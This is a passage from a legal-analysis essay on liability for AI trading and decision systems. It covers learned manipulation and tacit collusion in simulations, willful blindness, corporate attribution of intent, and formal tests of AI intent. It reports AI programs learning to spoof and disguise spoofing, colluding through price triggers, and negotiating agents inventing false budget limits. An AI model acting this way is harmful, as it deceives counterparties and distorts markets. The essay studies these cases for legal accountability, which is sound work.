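Suppose that θ is one cent and the price starts at $1.00. A trader who buys ten shares one at a time pushes the price up to $1.10. Selling all ten at once pushes it down by only 10^0.1 cents, or about 1.26 cents. In the model, each trade starts from the price left by the one before, so the shares cost $10.45 and sell for $11.00. The trader makes 55 cents without knowing anything about what the shares are worth. The model also includes a trading cost that grows with the size of the trade. If each share in a trade worsens that trade's price by 0.3 cents, the profit falls to 22 cents.

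Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two methods of finding such trades. The first started with the correct form of the price rule, estimated its parameters from data and calculated the best strategy. The second, a learning program, had the same amount of data but was not given the rule. The first method earned more when price swings were small, and the learning program earned more when they were moderate. Neither found a profitable manipulation when swings were large.

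The two methods would leave different evidence. A firm that used the calculation would have files with estimates of how far its own trades move the price, and a program that searches for ways to profit from those movements. A firm that used the learning program might have only a profit goal and a trading record. In markets where the learning program performs better, the firm would also have an honest reason for choosing it. The anti-spoofing provision wouldn't apply, because no orders were cancelled. A traditional manipulation charge would require effect intent, the aim of moving the price.

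This experiment made manipulation easier for the program to discover than it would be in a real market. The program had to finish with no shares, and the simulated price had no trend it could predict, so it could make money only by exploiting its own effect on the price. Some earlier experiments are even weaker evidence. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that in one, the researchers supplied the manipulative actions and the program learned only when to use them.

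### Trading programs that hold back together

Learning programs can also keep trading profits high, much as they keep shop prices high. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated two speculators who trade a new asset in each period and know its true value. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of all these orders and sets the price. When the speculators buy more of an undervalued asset, its price moves closer to its true value and they earn less per share, so colluding means trading less.

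Suppose an asset usually worth $100 is worth $112 today, and each share the speculators buy adds one cent to the price. The benchmark formulas in the study then give these results:

| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| Perfect cartel | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |

Each member of the cartel has an incentive to cheat. If one bought 450 shares while the other kept to 300, the cheater would earn $2,025 and the other only $1,350.

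Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the speculators. Q-learning is the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues used for product prices. Each program's only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. When there was little random trading, the programs scored about 0.75 on the profit-gain index, where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. In the example, each program would earn about $1,750.

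The programs reached high profits in two different ways, depending on the market:

- **Price triggers.** With little random trading, the last price reveals whether someone bought too much. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders. One equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average, but orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all made both programs trade aggressively for about two periods. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the index fell to zero.
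- **Over-pruning.** With a lot of random trading, an aggressive trade can lose heavily through bad luck. The program then gives that strategy a low value and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't discover its mistake. A lucky strategy gets repeated until its value is corrected. Both programs end up trading cautiously, and when the researchers forced one to trade aggressively, the other did not respond.

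Dou and colleagues call these collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and trading more expensive for other people. But a law against punishing rivals, like the one Harrington proposes for product prices, could cover only the price triggers.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the programs have no agreement and no intent. He is right about the current law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to securities trading but requires an agreement. His objection is strongest for over-pruning, because a speculator that becomes cautious after a bad loss is behaving as many people would. It is weaker for the price triggers, which have the same effect as an agreement without requiring one. In both cases, as with product prices, opacity adds little to the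 owner's protection.

No one knows how often this happens in real markets. The sessions took 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle, or about six hours to 19 months if a period lasted a millisecond. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets first. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

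### The European test

The European Union's *Market Abuse Regulation* (2014) puts less weight on the trader's purpose. Article 12 defines market manipulation to include any order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that is likely to hold a price at an artificial level. A trader can escape liability by showing that the order had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts.

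In a 2021 case against the trading company Vitol, France's highest administrative court held that a likely false signal was enough to breach a similar rule for energy markets, and that the regulator did not have to prove manipulative intent, according to *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*.

Under the EU's non-criminal rules on market manipulation, opacity gives a firm little advantage if its program learns to spoof. The regulator can start with the record of orders, which it can examine without anyone explaining the program. The firm then has to give a legitimate reason for the orders, and not knowing why the program placed them doesn't count as one. Opacity still gives some advantage in criminal cases, because the EU's separate directive on criminal penalties requires intent.

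Opacity can also help a firm avoid detection. In another simulation that *The Agentic Regulator* reviews, a program that generated orders learned to spoof and to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making.

The test also depends partly on purpose. Coscia's large orders were misleading because he didn't want anyone to trade against them, though his lawyer argued that they were real because anyone could have. When a program places the orders, a regulator has to infer a similar purpose from the program's behavior, such as whether it cancels orders whenever they are about to fill.

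Inferring an intent to manipulate from cancelled orders alone would implicate lawful traders. A market maker may offer to buy 10,000 shares and withdraw the offer five milliseconds later because related prices have fallen. Someone who relied on the offer may lose money, although the market maker was willing to trade when it made the offer. An investor may likewise cancel a large order after unexpected news. Under an annex to the EU's market abuse regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*, the listed warning signs don't necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

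The Coscia figures suggest a better test than counting cancellations. A compliance director at one exchange testified that traders normally place orders of about the same size and cancel them at a single rate. Coscia used two order sizes, and on that exchange his small orders were about 100 times more likely to trade than his large ones. A regulator could look for that difference, and for cancellations that follow the small order's execution rather than news. This test would protect most market makers, but it might miss a program that varied its order sizes.

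The European test is also less useful against the speculators in Dou and colleagues' experiment. Their orders are genuine but fewer than competitors would place, which is hard to call a false signal because informed traders normally try not to reveal what they know. The slow buying and fast selling in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment fit the rule better, because they move the price only to profit from the movement.

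### What regulators said in 2026

US regulators have not settled who is responsible for what trading software does. At a CFTC forum on October 28, 2026, CFTC chair Michael Selig asked how the agency's rules apply to software that trades crypto for users, and who is accountable for its actions. His example was a refrigerator that earns returns on its own cryptocurrency, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026).

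The Bank of England has been more openly worried. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). She also thought it unrealistic for a person to check everything such agents do. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could behave collusively and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

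A firm can face these problems without using a fully autonomous trader. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Human traders think fully autonomous agents are still "a long way off", partly because of the risk that an agent goes rogue (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

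Hall had been firmer about responsibility in 2024, when he warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading strategies went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But under a rule like the US ban on spoofing, a prosecutor would still have to prove what the head of trading intended.

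## Treating the choice not to know as knowledge

A head of trading who suspects that a program is spoofing may decide not to look into it, hoping that ignorance will be a defense. US courts often reject that defense under the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine works fairly well against a deployer that ignored a warning, but it doesn't apply to one that never suspected anything. It also can't substitute for proof of a purpose or an agreement when the law requires one.

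### The test from *Global-Tech*

The leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), reproduced on FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer that the French company SEB had patented in the United States. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryers had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that it had copied the design, and he didn't find SEB's. SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew the sales it encouraged infringed a patent, but had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Pentalpha learned of a lawsuit over the fryers.

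The Supreme Court ruled for SEB anyway. Justice Alito's opinion set two requirements for willful blindness:

1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Alito could see no reason for keeping the lawyer in the dark except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". But he rejected the lower court's test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. A known risk may be well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid the truth.

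Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. The Code does not require deliberate avoidance (Simons 2022). A manager who realizes that a model's output is very probably false therefore counts as knowing that it is false, even if he never stopped anyone from checking.

Under *Global-Tech*, much depends on whether declining to run a test is a "deliberate action". Alito wrote of "active efforts" to avoid knowing, but one of the decisions he cited for the two requirements treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had clear warning signs and "intentionally failed to investigate". A written order to stop testing should satisfy either reading, but merely not getting around to a test probably satisfies neither.

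### Why courts equate the two

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention it again. If ignorance always excused people, he could profit from the fraud and escape blame by making sure he never learned of it.

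That is a reason to punish him, but it doesn't explain why he deserves the same punishment as someone who knew. Courts usually answer that he is equally culpable. Sarch states this claim by comparing two people who commit the same act in identical circumstances, except that one knows the crucial fact and the other has chosen not to find out. If they are equally culpable, the law has a principled reason to treat the ignorance as knowledge.

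Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, doubted that willful ignorance is always as culpable as knowledge. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges perjury. Sarch also thinks many courts apply the doctrine too broadly. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, he bases his own version on a duty of reasonable investigation. On this view, the car executive is more culpable than an ordinary reckless person because he also refused to investigate when he had a duty to. The duty suits deployers well, since they can usually test a model and the people it harms usually can't.

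Some federal appeals courts also require that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense. The car executive might then avoid a finding of knowledge, because he wanted the money for his headquarters. So might a deployer that stopped testing to save money. Sarch rejects this requirement, and the Supreme Court didn't mention it in *Global-Tech*.

### Three banks with the same bad model

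Suppose a statute makes it a crime to knowingly give investors a false valuation. Three banks sell securities backed by mortgages, and each uses an opaque model to appraise the houses. All three models overvalue the houses by about a quarter.

A bank compared 50 appraisals with recent sale prices and found that 35 were far too high. A manager then ordered staff to run no more tests. A jury could easily find both elements of willful blindness. The manager's best defense is that he sincerely thought the sample was a fluke, because the first element concerns what he actually believed. That claim would be hard to accept with 35 bad appraisals, but plausible with five.

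**The bank that never tested** trusted the vendor and received no complaints. It believed nothing was wrong, so it was not willfully blind, however careless it was. Sarch notes that some philosophers would call a person who suspected nothing willfully ignorant, but criminal law requires suspicion.

A bank choosing between two equally accurate appraisal models took its lawyer's advice to buy the opaque one, because nobody could later prove what the bank had known about the model's errors. Pentalpha also wanted plausible deniability, but about a particular fact that it already thought likely. If the bank had no reason to think the appraisals were inflated, it doesn't meet the first element. The second is doubtful too, because the bank could have checked sale prices to learn whether an appraisal was wrong, even if the opaque model kept it from learning why. The result would change if the bank's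 previous model had overvalued houses and the bank bought the new one to avoid seeing the same problem again.

Proving what this bank believed may require the lawyer's advice, which is normally privileged. Courts make an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud, but they disagree about how far the exception extends. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court considered four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed legal advice about studies of teenage users. She found that lawyers had told the researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" research to reduce Meta's liability, while related lawsuits were under way. She applied the exception, though she found only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to commit misconduct. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked an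 appeals court to reverse the order, the court refused to intervene in July 2026 because it saw no clear and indisputable error.

A federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents in June 2026. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that earlier versions of the research had survived. The court ordered Meta to hand them over, so the plaintiffs could see every change, and it found that nobody had destroyed evidence.

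Neither ruling helps much against the bank that took a lawyer's advice. Choosing an opaque model doesn't destroy an explanation, because none ever existed. Advice to stop testing after a bad result would be closer to the advice to "block" research in the Washington case. A claimant might do better to argue that the lawyer was giving business advice about which software to buy. Daily Journal reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who is hearing claims against Meta in California, said that business advice from a lawyer is not necessarily privileged.

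### What recklessness adds

Recklessness is easier to prove than willful blindness because it requires neither a belief that the fact is highly probable nor an effort to stay ignorant. Investors who sue for securities fraud can often rely on it. The bank that stopped testing was plainly reckless. The bank that took a lawyer's advice was reckless if it knew of a substantial risk that the appraisals were inflated. Its reason for choosing the model would then count against it, because better accuracy might justify taking a risk but a wish to defeat lawsuits should not. The bank that never tested still avoids liability, because it wasn't aware of the risk.

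A deployer may also postpone the same test every quarter without deciding to remain ignorant. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) argues that the criminal law lacks good tools for dealing with lawyers, accountants and other professionals who recklessly remain ignorant in this way. Sarch proposes changing the law so that repeated recklessness of this kind can substitute for knowledge when the two are equally culpable. Today, a prosecutor could usually prove only recklessness.

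Neither doctrine is enough when a statute requires purpose. Bathaee suggests that a trader whose AI frequently places and cancels orders may suspect spoofing, and that a court might consider him willfully blind if he then fails to monitor or limit the AI. That could establish that he knew about the cancellations, but not that he had the intent the spoofing ban requires. An employer that avoids learning whom its network rejects might count as knowing that it rejects more women, but under *Feeney* the employer could still reply that it acted in spite of that result. Sarch accepts this limit and argues that no form of culpable ignorance should by itself count as purpose. This seems right, because a person can accept a harm without wanting it.

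Agreements are slightly different, because knowledge can satisfy part of what must be proved. In *United States v. Svoboda* (2003), which Sarch discusses, a federal appeals court said that conscious avoidance can count as the knowledge needed for an intent to join a conspiracy. A hotel manager who refuses to ask whether pricing software uses rivals' private data might therefore count as knowing that it does. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that he committed the hotel to a common scheme.

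### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee would change the intent tests themselves. His sliding scale sets a different rule for each combination of transparency and supervision:

| | Transparent model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Ordinary intent tests apply | Using the model without understanding it is evidence of the deployer's intent |
| **Less supervision** | The deployer is liable if it was negligent, like an employer that supervised an employee badly | The deployer bears the risks that come from the model's opacity |

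When people review each output, a court would ask whether they had good reason to rely on a model they couldn't understand. When the model acts alone, the court would look at how the deployer tested, limited and monitored it. If nobody supervised an opaque model, the court would ask only whether deploying it was reasonable.

Bathaee also adjusts the scale to his three kinds of intent test. For effect intent and gatekeeping intent, evidence of negligence would be enough when the AI acts autonomously. For basis intent, the deployer of an autonomous, opaque model would have to prove that its decisions were justified. The deployer could still cite the model's past accuracy.

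The table below compares the results for the three banks, assuming that their models issue appraisals without human review.

| Bank | Willful blindness | Recklessness | Bathaee's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped testing after a warning | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
| Never suspected, never tested | Not liable | Not liable | Probably liable, because it can't show that relying on the model was reasonable |
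| Chose opacity on a lawyer's advice | Liable only if it thought inflated appraisals were likely | Liable if it knew of a substantial risk | Liable unless the model's record or other safeguards justified relying on it |

The scale therefore does much more to remove the advantage of opacity than willful blindness does. It applies to the bank that never tested, and investors don't need the lawyer's email to win against the bank that took his advice. In the earlier formula, it raises q_O, the chance of losing in court with an opaque model, possibly above the chance with a transparent one.

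But it achieves this largely by replacing intent with negligence. Bathaee acknowledges that it would require a "full-scale revision of a wide range of laws". A legislature might reasonably make the careless bank compensate investors, but it should hesitate to call the bank a fraud or send its managers to prison.

The scale also gives deployers a reason to add supervision that accomplishes little. A bank could pay someone to approve 500 appraisals an hour and then claim that a person made every decision. Bathaee's partial answer is that blind reliance on an opaque model can itself be evidence of willful blindness or scienter. A court would have to examine how much the reviewer could see and how often the reviewer rejected an appraisal.

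### General doubts and particular suspicions

Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness requires a belief that a particular fact is highly probable. Knowing that models make mistakes is not enough. Every deployer knows that, so the doctrine would otherwise cover almost everyone who uses a model. This requirement protects honest deployers, but it also protects a company that is careful to keep its doubts general.

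Ignorance protects companies less when a model makes many decisions. A bank that issues 10,000 appraisals with a known error rate of 1 percent can be practically certain that about 100 are wrong, although it doesn't know which. If the bank tells investors the error rate, it hasn't deceived them about it, but if it tells them that every appraisal is sound, it knows that the statement is false. Nobody then needs to invoke willful blindness to establish knowledge.

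Another objection is that nobody fully understands a large model, so the law shouldn't blame a deployer for failing to. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) answers with the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between gaps in our knowledge that we know about and gaps we can't yet imagine. Companies can design tests for the gaps they know about, and the existence of others doesn't excuse them from doing so. The bank in the example only had to compare appraisals with sale prices, which doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings.

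The objection is stronger when no practical test exists. Sarch's definition handles this case better than the *Model Penal Code* does, because it covers only people who deliberately fail to take reasonably available steps to find out. Sarch imagines a man who thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that a suitcase contains drugs but has no feasible way to check. Sarch believes the Code would wrongly treat this man as knowing about the drugs.

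### The penalty on testing

The most serious objection is that willful blindness can punish companies for testing. A bank that ran a test and then stopped is liable, though it would not have been if it had never tested. A lawyer who wanted only to minimize the risk of a finding of knowledge might therefore advise every client never to test.

A company can test its model without ending up worse off. A bank that finds inflated appraisals and corrects them before selling anything has deceived nobody. Testing is riskiest when the model has been in use for years, because the results may then help earlier investors prove their claims. A safe harbor, a rule that protects companies that meet certain conditions, can reduce that risk.

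For some time, US credit law has given a privilege to lenders that voluntarily test whether they comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, applicants and government agencies can't use the results to prove a violation of that law. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action, which can include offering credit to people it wrongly rejected. The lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defense.

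A lender could test a model by submitting invented applicants who differ only in sex. The privilege would probably protect this test, because it covers tests that create new information, such as those with fictitious applicants. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so a lender that counts how many women its model has rejected gets no protection, although this is one of the cheapest and most useful tests. Claimants can also find out whether the lender ran a protected test at all.

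The condition that lenders correct the problems they find is sensible, but they can avoid it by claiming attorney-client privilege, which the rule also allows and which doesn't require them to fix anything. Workday used this privilege to withhold its bias tests. A lender that expects bad results may prefer to have its lawyers run the test.

Texas offers a broader defense. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) bars courts from holding a company liable under the state's AI law if the company discovers the violation through testing, including adversarial testing. The defense doesn't expressly require the company to fix the problem, though a separate provision bars the attorney general from suing if the company cures the violation within 60 days of a notice. The defense may matter little in discrimination cases, because the law already requires intent and a company would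 rarely need a test to discover its own intentions. Testing might still reveal that a rogue employee had built a biased system.

A safe harbor like the federal one removes some of the legal risk of testing, but it gives a bank that has never tested and suspects no problem little reason to start. The bank would have a stronger reason if the law treated a willful failure to audit as evidence of intent, as Ajunwa proposes for hiring systems, or made the bank liable for carelessness.

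## Attributing a system's conduct and purpose to the company

Willful blindness requires somebody who suspected the truth. If a trading program has learned to spoof and nobody at the firm suspected it, a prosecutor has to find the intent somewhere else. A company has no mind, so courts use rules of attribution to decide whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. These rules were written for human employees, and several lawyers and computer scientists now want to extend them to a company's systems, or even to the program itself.

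### Whose state of mind counts

Under the US doctrine of respondeat superior, the intent of almost any employee acting within the job counts as the company's, even if the employee disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local tourism association. A federal appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction even though the hotel's managers had told the agent to stay out of the scheme.

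The traditional English rule is much narrower. The Australian law professor Elise Bant explains in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) that only a senior person who represents the company's "directing mind and will", such as the managing director, counts as the company. She quotes another scholar's complaint that the rule "works best in cases where it is needed least". The owner of a small firm usually knows what the firm is doing, but in a large firm the relevant knowledge rarely reaches the board. In 2023 Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes such as fraud.

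Many Australian statutes are closer to the US rule and treat the states of mind of employees and agents as the company's. But these statutes still require one individual who had the necessary state of mind (Bant 2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*).

None of these rules helps a prosecutor with the spoofing program. A US prosecutor may look for intent in the trader, the programmer and the head of compliance, and an English one perhaps only in the most senior, but neither will find that anyone intended to cancel orders.

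### Control and benefit

Most liability requires a harmful act as well as a guilty state of mind, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argues that algorithms make even the act hard to attribute to a company. In 2015 a robot at a car-parts plant entered an area it should not have been in and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He couldn't simply argue that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act that had led to her death.

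Diamantis would treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own. The law already treats employees' conduct this way because a company controls their work and benefits from it, and he thinks both reasons apply equally to algorithms. A court would have to find that the company controlled the algorithm and benefited from it, but it wouldn't have to treat the algorithm as a person. The trading firm would clearly qualify, since it sets the program's goal, can switch it off and keeps the profits. A leased hiring tool is a harder case because the vendor and the employer each control part of it and both benefit.

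This would make the program's orders the firm's orders, but it would not establish the firm's intent. In earlier work, Diamantis proposed inferring a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused them. A court could then infer an intent to spoof from ten thousand repetitions of the same trading pattern, without anyone having to explain how the program works.

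A pattern doesn't always show a purpose. A hiring network may consistently rank women lower, but under *Feeney* an employer that merely accepts this result has not discriminated intentionally. If courts inferred intent from the selection figures alone, they would erase the line between disparate impact and disparate treatment. Inferring purpose from a pattern is more convincing for spoofing, where the pattern makes little commercial sense unless the large orders are meant to move the price.

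### Adding up what employees know

Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what different employees knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller checks at once. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

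This would help in a case against a bank whose appraisal model goes wrong because of missing data. Suppose one analyst knows that the square-footage column is empty and another knows that the model relies on that column. A court could find that the bank knows the appraisals are unreliable, even though neither analyst does.

The collective knowledge doctrine combines what employees know, but combining their innocent purposes into a guilty one is much harder to justify. Some courts won't even combine knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The doctrine also requires that someone know each piece of the combined knowledge, so if only the trained model contains the pattern that leads to spoofing,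 adding up what the employees know will not reveal it.

### Reading purpose from a company's systems

Bant's theory of systems intentionality holds that a company's intentions are found in the systems, policies and practices it adopts, so she would have courts examine those instead of searching for individuals. A system exists to achieve some outcome, so a court that has identified the system can work out its purpose objectively. She thinks this applies equally when automated processes have replaced all the people in the system.

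Two judges of Australia's highest court used this reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online diplomas for roughly A$13,000 to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and each student then owed the government that amount plus 20 percent. A student who stayed enrolled in a A$15,000 course past every deadline would owe A$18,000, even if they never logged in.

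The college paid recruiters on commission, which gave them a reason to sign up people who were unsuitable or didn't understand the debt. It had two safeguards against this. An employee phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the recruiter would no longer be with them, and the college withdrew students who never logged in and couldn't be reached. In September 2015, after enrollments fell, the college removed both.

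The regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct. The college replied that it had not intended the risks to materialize, but the court dismissed its appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot wrote that this argument depended on an incomplete account of the facts. Justice Gordon went further. AICD's *High Court confirms officers' liability in corporate wrongdoing* quotes her reasoning that "systems are objectively designed to achieve certain ends" and so reveal what a company intends. According to Bant, Justice Edelman also thought that a court could establish a company's state of mind without evidence about responsible individuals. Justices Gordon and Edelman both found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally.

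Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* called the case's implications "huge" and expected them to extend to wrongdoing through AI. That may be right, but the case is weak evidence for it. Bant herself calls the endorsement of her theory "partial and constrained". The statute expressly covers systems of conduct, unlike most intent requirements. Managers also knew about the risks. The court held Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, personally liable because he knew the essential facts, whether or not he realized that they amounted to unconscionable conduct. A more traditional court could probably have attributed the knowledge of people like him to the company.

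The theory is easiest to apply to what people do around a model. A trading firm that switches off its alerts for cancelled orders looks quite like a college that stops phoning applicants, and a court could draw a similar conclusion about its purpose. The theory is harder to apply to a strategy the model learned on its own. A court that considers only what the firm designed would find that the purpose is profit, while one that considers everything the model regularly does would treat almost any repeated side effect as intentional.

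Bant allows for practices that develop without anyone planning them. A firm that has let its program spoof for a year has arguably adopted spoofing as a practice, but it would be unfair to say so after one morning. The theory therefore depends on how much time the firm had to notice the spoofing, which brings it closer to negligence than its name suggests.

Bant has since applied the theory to corporate groups, which matters if a company keeps its model in a subsidiary. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* extends the theory to public bodies that automate their work.

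### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal still looked to a human's state of mind, and chose the programmer's. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the program without that data, and it sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

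Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, and so examined what the programmer had known and believed up to the time of the trades. B2C2 won because he had not set the price to exploit other people's mistakes.

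This approach doesn't transfer well to a learned model, even though a trained neural network can also be deterministic once it has stopped learning. The programmer's knowledge was informative in *Quoine* because he had picked the figure of 10 bitcoin himself and could explain why. The programmer of a neural network could explain only its goal and training data, and may work for a vendor and know nothing about how the deployer uses the model.

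A court could still consider what the programmer learned from tests before the trades. But the less the programmer understood, the safer the company would be, which gives companies a reason to use opaque programs. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. His test can be applied to any kind of program because it uses an objective standard instead of actual knowledge.

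### Giving weight to the AI's own behavior

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts have never needed to find a real mental state, because legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because he had appeared serious. US statutes also recognize contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. If the second vending-machine manager's model orders 500 bottles of water, she probably has to pay for them.

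Her model's price deal with rivals is less straightforward. Gervais and Nay point out that people who delegate broad discretion normally bear the risk of how an agent uses it, and *Hilton Hotels* shows that this risk can include antitrust crimes. A court that accepted the comparison between a model and an employee could treat the deal as the manager's agreement. But this would extend the law, because the purchasing agent in *Hilton Hotels* was a person with his own intent.

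Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent:

- **Persistence.** An agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. In 50 trials it often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal.
- **Negotiation.** Two agents negotiated a software license 100 times, with goals but no script. They always reached a deal. Along the way they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

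The persistence result is weak evidence of anything like intent. The researchers gave the agent a lawful goal and it kept pursuing it, so we learn little about whether an agent would form an unlawful one. The negotiation result is more useful because nobody had told the agents to bluff. It is mainly evidence of the deployer's state of mind, since a company that knows about such results can't easily claim to be surprised when its own agent deceives a customer. Gervais and Nay likewise use the experiments to support findings of recklessness.

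One proposal uses five factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, its opacity, and how risky the setting is. Opacity would count against the deployer. If a company controls a system and can't explain what the system did, a court could draw an adverse inference or accept weaker proof from the claimant. This would directly reduce the advantage of using an opaque model, but it would also burden a hospital that chose one because it diagnosed patients more accurately. The factors have no fixed weights, so companies would struggle to predict the result.

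### Formal definitions of a program's intention

In *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, Ashton (2020) says that a program directly intends a result if it aims for that result and chooses an action that can foreseeably cause it. His example is a delivery drone crossing a square city from corner to corner, with a no-fly zone in the middle. The direct route takes 2.8 units and the way around takes 3.4. If the drone enters the zone, its stored estimate for the trip shows whether it planned to. An estimate of 2.8 means it planned to go through, while 3.4 means it planned to go around and the wind blew it off course.

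This test requires access to the program's internal estimates, and the program has to represent the forbidden result in some way. Ashton notes that many learning programs react to inputs and have no model of the world. Under a strict definition of intent, these programs could never intend to break the law, which might protect their owners from prosecution. A deployer could exploit this by choosing a design that can't represent the harm.

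Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, avoid much of this problem by testing behavior. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good. In simplified form, an agent that follows policy π intends outcome Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π

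Another condition excludes any outcome that isn't needed to make this true. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth $5,000 and the insurance pays $20,000.

| Outcome guaranteed without a fire | Bob's gain from burning | Bob's gain from not burning | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance payment | $15,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
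| The loss of Alice's car | $15,000 | $0 | No |

An investigator can apply the same idea without knowing an agent's goals, by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behavior. Ward and colleagues applied this test to published experiments with a coin-collecting video game. One program was trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so it had not been aiming for the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

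An expert could test the trading program in a similar way, by simulating a market in which the price falls without the program's orders. If the program then stops placing large sell orders, it had been placing them to push the price down. As with the earlier tests of pricing and trading programs, the expert needs only a working copy. The test would usually clear the hiring network, because even if women were certain to be rejected anyway, a network that predicted sales less accurately would still be worse.

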